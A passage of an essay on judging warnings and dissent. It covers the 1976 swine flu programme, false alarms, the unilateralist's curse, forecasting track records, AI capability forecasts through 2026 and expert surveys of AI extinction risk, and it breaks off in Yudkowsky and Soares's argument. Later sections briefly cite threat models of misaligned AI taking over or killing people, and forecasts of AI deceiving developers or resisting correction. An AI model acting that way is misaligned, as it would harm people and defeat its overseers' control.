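In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the government had little time to decide. Manufacturers had just finished making the next season's vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, as usual. Slaughtering them would have delayed any new vaccine by several months.

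An advisory committee recommended mass vaccination on 10 March, and only one member said the government should stockpile the vaccine and not give it yet. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The government budgeted $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came.

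The vaccine also harmed some recipients, who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which implies some 450 cases among the 45 million. Between 3 and 10 percent of people with the syndrome die, so the programme may have caused roughly 14 to 45 deaths. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

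Here most of the experts raised the alarm, and the lone dissenter wanted to do less. It is less clear whether the experts were wrong to recommend a vaccine, since a small chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 could have justified a large expense. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who had pressed for immediate vaccination, still defended that position thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sencer and Millar also defend the decision, arguing that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. But David Sencer had directed the agency that proposed the programme, and he lost his job after it failed.

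The stockpile shows why people should compare precautions with each other as well as with doing nothing. Moving from a cheaper precaution to a more expensive one is worthwhile when

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((r₂ − r₁)L),

where C₁ and r₁ describe the cheaper precaution and C₂ and r₂ the more expensive one. Suppose that a pandemic would have cost $10 billion. A stockpile would have cost $100 million and averted 40 percent of the loss, while immediate vaccination would have cost $200 million, including the harm from side effects, and averted 50 percent. The stockpile is worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic is above 2.5 percent, but vaccinating at once is better only above 10 percent. These figures are invented, and a slower stockpile campaign would have saved fewer people if the virus had spread quickly. Still, someone who put the chance at 5 percent could have agreed with the committee about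 the danger and with the dissenter about what to do.

The programme was also slow to respond to good news. No one found swine flu outside Fort Dix in the following months, yet mass vaccination went ahead in the autumn. One lesson Sencer and Millar list is that a programme is harder to change or stop once it is a presidential initiative.

### The smoke from Kuwait

In January 1991, a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan and several atmospheric scientists warned that if Iraq set Kuwait's oil wells on fire, smoke might rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for months and damage harvests across much of South Asia. Sagan compared the possible effect with that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a year without a summer in parts of Europe and North America. The physicist Fred Singer disagreed on television, predicting that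 the smoke would rise only about 3,000 feet and that rain would remove it within days.

Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews did not put out the last fire until November. Sagan later wrote in *The Demon-Haunted World* that the sky over the Persian Gulf was black at noon and temperatures there fell by 4 to 6°C. The smoke rose higher than Singer had predicted, but little of it reached the stratosphere, where it could have stayed for months. The harm Sagan had forecast for South Asia did not occur, and he listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

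The war continued despite the warning, so the false alarm did little harm except to the forecasters' credibility. Changing the war plan would have been a poor precaution even if the danger had been real, because Iraq might have burned the wells anyway. Suppose failed harvests would have cost $50 billion, and a new plan would have cost $10 billion and averted a fifth of that loss. The threshold for changing the plan would then be 100 percent. If spending $100 million on grain reserves and firefighting equipment would have averted a tenth of the loss, the threshold for that spending would be only 2 percent.

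### Repeated false alarms

When a community acts on small probabilities of danger, most of its precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if the probabilities are accurate. With a threshold of 2 percent, this may be true of up to 49 out of 50 precautions.

False alarms can make people ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modify the meteorologists' rule so that the share of people who obey a warning depends on how often past warnings were false. In their model, forecasters can do more good by setting the probability threshold for a warning above the ratio of cost to loss.

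Suppose a town receives ten warnings that each have a 10 percent chance of coming true and forty that each have a 3 percent chance. C is again 1, L is 100 and r is 0.5. If everyone obeys, each stronger warning is worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 and each weaker one is worth 0.03 × 50 − 1 = 0.5. Issuing all fifty is worth 60, compared with 40 for the stronger ones alone. But if so many false alarms lead half the people to ignore every warning, issuing all fifty is worth only 30, and the town would do better to issue just the ten.

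The model cannot predict how quickly real people stop listening. Officials can reduce the problem by choosing cheap precautions for weak warnings and by publishing a probability with each one. The probabilities also help people judge the person giving the warnings fairly. If someone warns of twenty separate dangers and correctly gives each a 3 percent chance, there is a 54 percent chance that none of them will happen, so twenty false alarms are little evidence that their estimates were wrong. If they had given each danger a 50 percent chance, the chance of twenty false alarms would have been about one in a million if those estimates were right.

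### Tiny chances of enormous losses

As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if he doesn't get it. If each life is worth $1 million, then under the rule you should pay whenever the chance that he is telling the truth exceeds 1 in 100 million billion, and the same reasoning could justify almost anything.

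Price answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second point may be enough in the case of AI, but it does not show what to do when a probability is tiny.

A more general answer is that the stranger can make his threat ten times bigger without offering any more evidence. If each increase makes the threat at least ten times less believable, the expected loss stops growing. The value of a precaution also depends on how much less likely it makes the disaster. If the stranger's word is the only evidence, paying him might be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one.

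Some people would ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million. This rule is easy to apply but handles many small risks badly. If a thousand independent dangers each fall just below that cutoff, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 1 in 1,000.

It seems better to ask for some evidence of the danger beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. Boisjoly had evidence from soot and a bench test, and the scientists who warned about COVID-19 had detected virus in the air. People should be equally wary of reassurance based on tiny probabilities. If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly wrong and a 1 in 10 chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about 1 in 10,000.

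### The unilateralist's curse

So far the decision has belonged to one person or body. When several people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger may decide for everyone. Many landowners could have released wild rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants overran large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N people each have a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

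1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each err independently 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The most favourable judgement decides the outcome, rather than the majority's as in Condorcet's theorem, and it becomes less reliable as the group grows.

When anyone can block an action, mistaken objections can stop many good ones. If ten engineers could each stop a launch, and each independently made the mistake of stopping a safe one 10 percent of the time, together they would stop about 65 percent of safe launches. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a delay would be compared with a disaster.

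Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may take too long, and sharing may itself be the dangerous act. Another is for each person to allow for the fact that a lone actor is probably the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of the model, which measures benefit in units of the typical error, each person should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. If only one person were able to act, any estimate above zero would be enough.

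Finally, people can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, for instance by following existing rules or holding a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and a conference the next year produced guidelines. If the ten people in the example act only when at least six agree, the chance of a harmful action falls from 65 percent to about 0.015 percent, provided their errors are independent.

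A vote can also silence someone who is right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede it is far from clear that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as an admission that the historical record counts against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, as happens with scientific mavericks, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They add that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that they benefited from the curse.

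The curse is a much stronger argument against releasing a dangerous virus than against warning people about one. A person who takes a warning to those in charge, as Boisjoly did, leaves the decision with them. He told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. A warning that reveals how to build a weapon is different, because one person's decision to publish it can't be undone.

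## What forecasting records show about consensus and bold outliers

A single spectacular success is poor evidence of forecasting skill, and it can even be a sign of bad judgement. This matters because people who hear a warning often ask whether the person giving it has been right before. Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise, but an economist who foresaw the last financial crisis is not necessarily a good person to ask about the next one.

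### When a correct forecast counts against the forecaster

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue for this conclusion with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reasoning. Extreme outcomes are so rare that forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a striking sign predict them more often, so when an extreme event happens, they are more likely to have predicted it. Christina Fang warns that "forecaster of the year" awards could go to "a procession of cranks".

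Suppose the stock market crashes in 5 years out of 100, and a warning sign appears in 4of those 5 years and in 19 of the other 95. Careful forecasters work out that a crash follows the sign only 4 times in 23, or about 17 percent of the time, so they never predict one. Excitable forecasters predict a crash every time they see the sign, so they foresee four of the five crashes, while the careful forecasters foresee none. But the excitable forecasters are wrong in 20 years, and the careful ones in only 5.

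Suppose a few forecasters have found a better sign, which also appears in four out of five crash years but in only 1 percent of other years. They are right to predict a crash when they see this sign. But a crash doesn't distinguish them from the excitable forecasters, because both groups were equally likely to predict it. If there are ten excitable forecasters for each skilled one, someone who predicted the crash has a 1 in 11 chance of being skilled.

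The quiet years are more informative. An excitable forecaster has an 11 percent chance of raising no false alarms in ten of them, while a skilled one has a 90 percent chance. Such a record would therefore raise the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 9 percent to about 46 percent.

The laboratory results were consistent with the model. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes. According to Warwick Business School, people who made wild predictions in the laboratory tended to be nonconformists with a high tolerance for risk.

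Denrell and Fang studied real forecasts from a Wall Street Journal survey of about 50 economists. They used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an extreme outcome as one at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other experts.

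One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005 while others were predicting weaker growth and lower inflation. He was right and came first in the survey, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

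The investors' blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is too short a period, and that the measure of bold success may be tied to forecasting error by the way it is calculated. The short period is a real weakness, since a few surprises in the American economy could account for much of the pattern. The second objection is less convincing, because a correct extreme forecast lowers a forecaster's average error. Forecasters with more of them should therefore have smaller errors, unless they also miss badly on other questions. The blog reports a correlation of 0.53 between the measure and average error, so forecasters with more correct extreme forecasts tended to have larger errors.

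Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That depends on how much luck the task involves. He points out that nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres without skill, but unskilled traders can get rich. Predicting that the market will crash next year is more like trading, while Shechtman's claim that an alloy had a forbidden symmetry was more like the race, because other laboratories could make the alloy and check its symmetry.

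### Checking forecasts only after a disaster

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. Some listeners thought he sounded like a madman, but within a year or two he was famous. Keohane lists some later forecasts that Roubini got wrong. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. Keohane picked these misses, just as Roubini's admirers picked the hit, so these examples do not show how good his forecasts were overall.

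People usually pay attention to old forecasts only when something dramatic has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show how misleading this can be. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, called the extremist, added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. The ideal forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the ideal forecaster missed by an average of 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16.

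An onlooker can avoid this trap by selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome. In the simulation, when the ideal forecaster predicts an unusually high number, the outcomes average that number. When the extremist predicts one, the outcomes average 2.5 below the forecast. To judge a person who gives warnings, an onlooker would collect every warning that person has issued and check how many came true, rather than start from the disasters and look for who predicted them.

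Judging people by disasters alone can also be unjust. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If experts can go to prison for missing a disaster but face no penalty for a false alarm, they have a strong reason to predict disaster every time.

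### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided these problems by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article by the journalist David Epstein, describes his 20-year project. Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics, who averaged more than 12 years' experience, for specific probabilities of future events. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called sure things did not happen.

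Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. The columnist Nicholas Kristof, quoted in a post by Marquette University Law School, describes the hedgehogs as having a focused worldview and strong convictions, and the foxes as more cautious, more prone to doubt themselves and more willing to adjust their views. He says the foxes were far more likely to be right, and that no other difference between the forecasters mattered as much. Keohane adds that the experts most in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions.

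This is a reason to doubt a dissenter who explains everything by a single theory. But the members of a large majority can be hedgehogs too. They can all be committed to the same big idea, as the doctors who blamed stomach ulcers on acid perhaps were, and the dissenter may be the one who draws on several kinds of evidence.

Tetlock's figures also give reason to distrust experts who dismiss a danger as impossible. If such dismissals are wrong 15 percent of the time, and a precaution is worth taking whenever the danger has more than a 2 percent chance of being real, a dismissal is not enough reason to skip the precaution. The 15 percent comes from political and economic questions, though, and engineers who call a failure impossible may be right far more often.

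### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in scored tournaments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked in four stages over four months and had incentives to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Three years later, the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers.

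The experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate of these groups, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, about the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile.

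Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also estimated the chances of AI reaching the scores it later achieved on three written tests. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3 percent for mathematics, 7.2 percent for general knowledge and 20.1 percent for reading, while the experts gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, respectively.

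These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, but less than they seem to. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give odds of about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent. If AI improves quickly in general, it will probably do better than expected on all four, so together they may not be much stronger evidence for the experts' view than a single result.

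The experts' greater optimism about technology made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who had seen only the AI questions might have concluded that experts foresee technological change better than generalists do.

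The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the middle of a group and its 84th percentile. But it did not beat a simple calculation that extended existing trends, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule of always predicting no change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median also cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, and nearly everyone underestimated AI.

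### Forecasts of AI since the end of 2024

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

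AI advanced faster than Todd and most other forecasters expected. In August 2025, Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026. It passed that mark in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it had reached $100 billion by July.

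He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old and new trends. He also did not appreciate that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as large as one from 10 to 20 percent.

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these seven problems, with a computer-checked proof. The median estimate still left some chance of an early solution. If the chance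 had been the same every year, a 50 percent chance over 30 years would have implied a 4 percent chance in the first 21 months. In a later forecast, Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but this is the sort of success that Denrell and Fang warn about. One correct bold forecast could come from good judgement or from a habit of making bold forecasts about AI, and telling which would require a complete list of his predictions. Marcus should also be judged on his full record, because someone who dismisses many bold claims will usually be right and occasionally be badly wrong.

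Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse them. The median forecasts were close to the actual results on most tests of AI ability.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
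| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
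| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified around the time of the survey. Forecasters who knew this had a much smaller increase left to predict. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to be reluctant to publish results showing that their models could hack.

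The respondents were also unlike most experts. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They formed a consensus within a community that took rapid progress seriously, but the wider field had different expectations. Someone who wanted to defer to consensus in early 2025 would have got quite different forecasts depending on whom they counted as experts.

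### How the boldest scenario did

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, described much faster AI progress than most people expected. In it, AI takes over programming in 2027 and then improves itself until it is far more capable than any human. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its writers, later checked its predictions for 2025 and estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At that speed, a year of events in the scenario would take about 16 months.

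The errors went in both directions. The scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. It had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion.

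Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, which left room for favourable choices, but they seem to have been fairly strict. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given them a score of 75 percent in February, but they rejected that method as less informative. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks had grown at 66 percent of the speed shown in the graph, but at 104 percent of the speed their model actually implied.

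The consensus forecast of AI progress was therefore too slow, and the boldest well-known scenario was too fast. The scenario was closer to the truth than the forecast by researchers who expected a major mathematical result around 2054. It was meant to describe the single most likely course of events, which Todd notes came earlier than its writers' median dates.

*AI 2027* is better evidence of skill than a single lucky prediction, because it made many predictions and its writers reported the failures. But most of the predictions depended on one underlying claim, that AI would keep improving quickly. If the errors in 20 predictions have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for the value of a panel they are worth about two independent predictions (20/10.5). People also study the scenario's record partly because progress was fast. If progress had stalled in 2025, they would be studying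 the record of whichever sceptic had most boldly predicted a stall.

Extending recent trends would have corrected several of these mistakes, as it would have on many of the tournament's questions. Onlookers should therefore compare a dissenter's forecasts with a simple trend as well as with the experts' forecasts. A dissenter who beats the experts only by trusting the trend has done something useful, but has not shown an ability to predict when the trend will break.

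### From capabilities to dangers

We may learn little about AI's dangers from knowing who forecast its capabilities well. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between how accurate people's short-term forecasts were and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025.

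This null result is weaker than it may appear. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and accuracy on the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judgement about AI, so a real connection could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results don't support dismissing either the worried or the unworried as bad forecasters.

Capability forecasts help estimate when powerful AI will arrive, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put the first figure at 20 percent for 2035. The optimist puts the second at 2 percent and the pessimist at 40 percent, so their overall estimates are 0.4 and 8 percent. Rapid progress then persuades both to raise the first figure to 60 percent.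 Their overall estimates triple, to 1.2 and 24 percent, but the pessimist's is still twenty times the optimist's because the progress gave them no evidence about the second figure.

The update can still change what they should do. If a precaution is worth taking above a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the optimist should now support it, even though they are no more pessimistic about what powerful AI would do. Rapid progress might also raise the second figure, since people would have less time to make the systems safe, but that claim needs its own evidence.

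People can underestimate how well AI will do on tests without underestimating its effects, so experts' record of underestimating AI's abilities doesn't show that they are underestimating its dangers. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey expected 2 percent of Americans to call computers or technological change the country's biggest problem, three times the actual share. Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on national income or employment by late 2026.

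The AI Digest survey came closest to measuring danger when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' risks. The median forecasts gave a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Together, these implied about one and a half rises, but all three ratings rose. According to Epoch AI, the forecasters had particularly underestimated how much a model could help people with little training to create a CBRN threat. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models could help somebody do. They do not measure whether anyone was harmed, or whether a model would escape its developers' control.

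Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor way to find out which forecaster is right. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gave 0.1 percent, and that both spread the risk evenly over the years. Four years without a catastrophe had a probability of 99.5 percent on the first view and more than 99.9 percent on the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.005 in favour of the less worried forecaster, which is almost no evidence.

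More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent, so a yes would favor the experts' view by a factor of nine, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of only about 1.09. This question is about capability. Forecasts of how often AI systems deceive their developers or resist correction would bear more directly on the danger, and people could score them within months, although small failures might still be a poor guide to large ones.

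## Minority warnings among AI alignment researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about the dangers of AI than anyone else. By 2022 he was saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, was almost certain to kill everyone. He and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to persuade others to take the danger seriously, but few of those they persuaded are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. An onlooker needs to know what the other experts think to decide how much weight his warning deserves.

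### What AI researchers think

The most cited figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The survey asked a random 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Among researchers who received slightly different wordings, the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

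Critics suspect the survey exaggerates the field's concern. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he objected to the framing. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who started reached the end. The median was also 5 percent among researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

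That makes it unlikely that a few enthusiasts produced the 5 percent, but it also means that many answers are quick guesses by people who had hardly considered the question. Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, so nobody knows how the other 85 percent would have answered.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, that asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. This result is compatible with that of the smaller survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The larger survey also had a lower response rate. About 8 percent of the people invited started it, and the analysis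 covers about 4 percent.

Smaller groups have since answered more specific questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and may revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of AI experts who made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk agreed to share their estimates.

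| Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI risk experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Mean about 17%, or 9% with practical precautions |
| Leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
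| AI experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

These figures describe different outcomes, so averaging them would be misleading. The Delphi panel's threshold was also much easier to reach than the others. Its members put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 5 percent or more for each of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, including environmental harm and unemployment. They may believe catastrophe is that likely, or survey respondents may seldom give very small probabilities.

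Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In one 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The surveys support a consensus on a fairly weak claim. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and claims a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Yet it also reports that only 38 percent of researchers in the 2023 survey gave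 extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

### How rare near-certainty is

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 70 percent, so no more than about one researcher in twenty gave a figure above 70 percent. Even among the 59 leaders in AI safety, only nine gave 70 percent or more, and nobody went above 95 percent.

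*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public figures' estimates of the risk, including above 95 percent for Yudkowsky, 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton and 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio pioneered the methods behind modern AI. Several of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agree with him and have examined his arguments closely, so he is more like a member of a minority school, such as the physicists who favour pilot waves, than a lone dissenter.

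Such lists can mislead because people mean different things by "doom". The same list gives 46 percent for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Christiano published that figure in 2023 as his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

Researchers who are far from certain of disaster can still be very worried. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will kill or enslave people or otherwise end normal life within a year. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

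Some of the gap between Yudkowsky and his colleagues also comes from confusing two questions: how likely disaster would be if somebody built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's methods, and whether anybody will do so before the methods improve. In September 2026, Christiano said he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it before alignment became more robust, according to Axios. That is close to Yudkowsky's view on the first question.

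Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent with today's methods and 5 percent with much better ones. One thinks the better methods have a 10 percent chance of arriving in time, so her overall estimate is 81.5 percent. The other puts that chance at 80 percent, so his overall estimate is 22 percent. They largely agree about how dangerous a badly aligned superintelligence would be, but disagree about how research and politics will go.

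### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They also helped to write a shorter version, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), *The Problem*, which rests on four claims about AI and one about policy:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. In the board game Go, it went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one.
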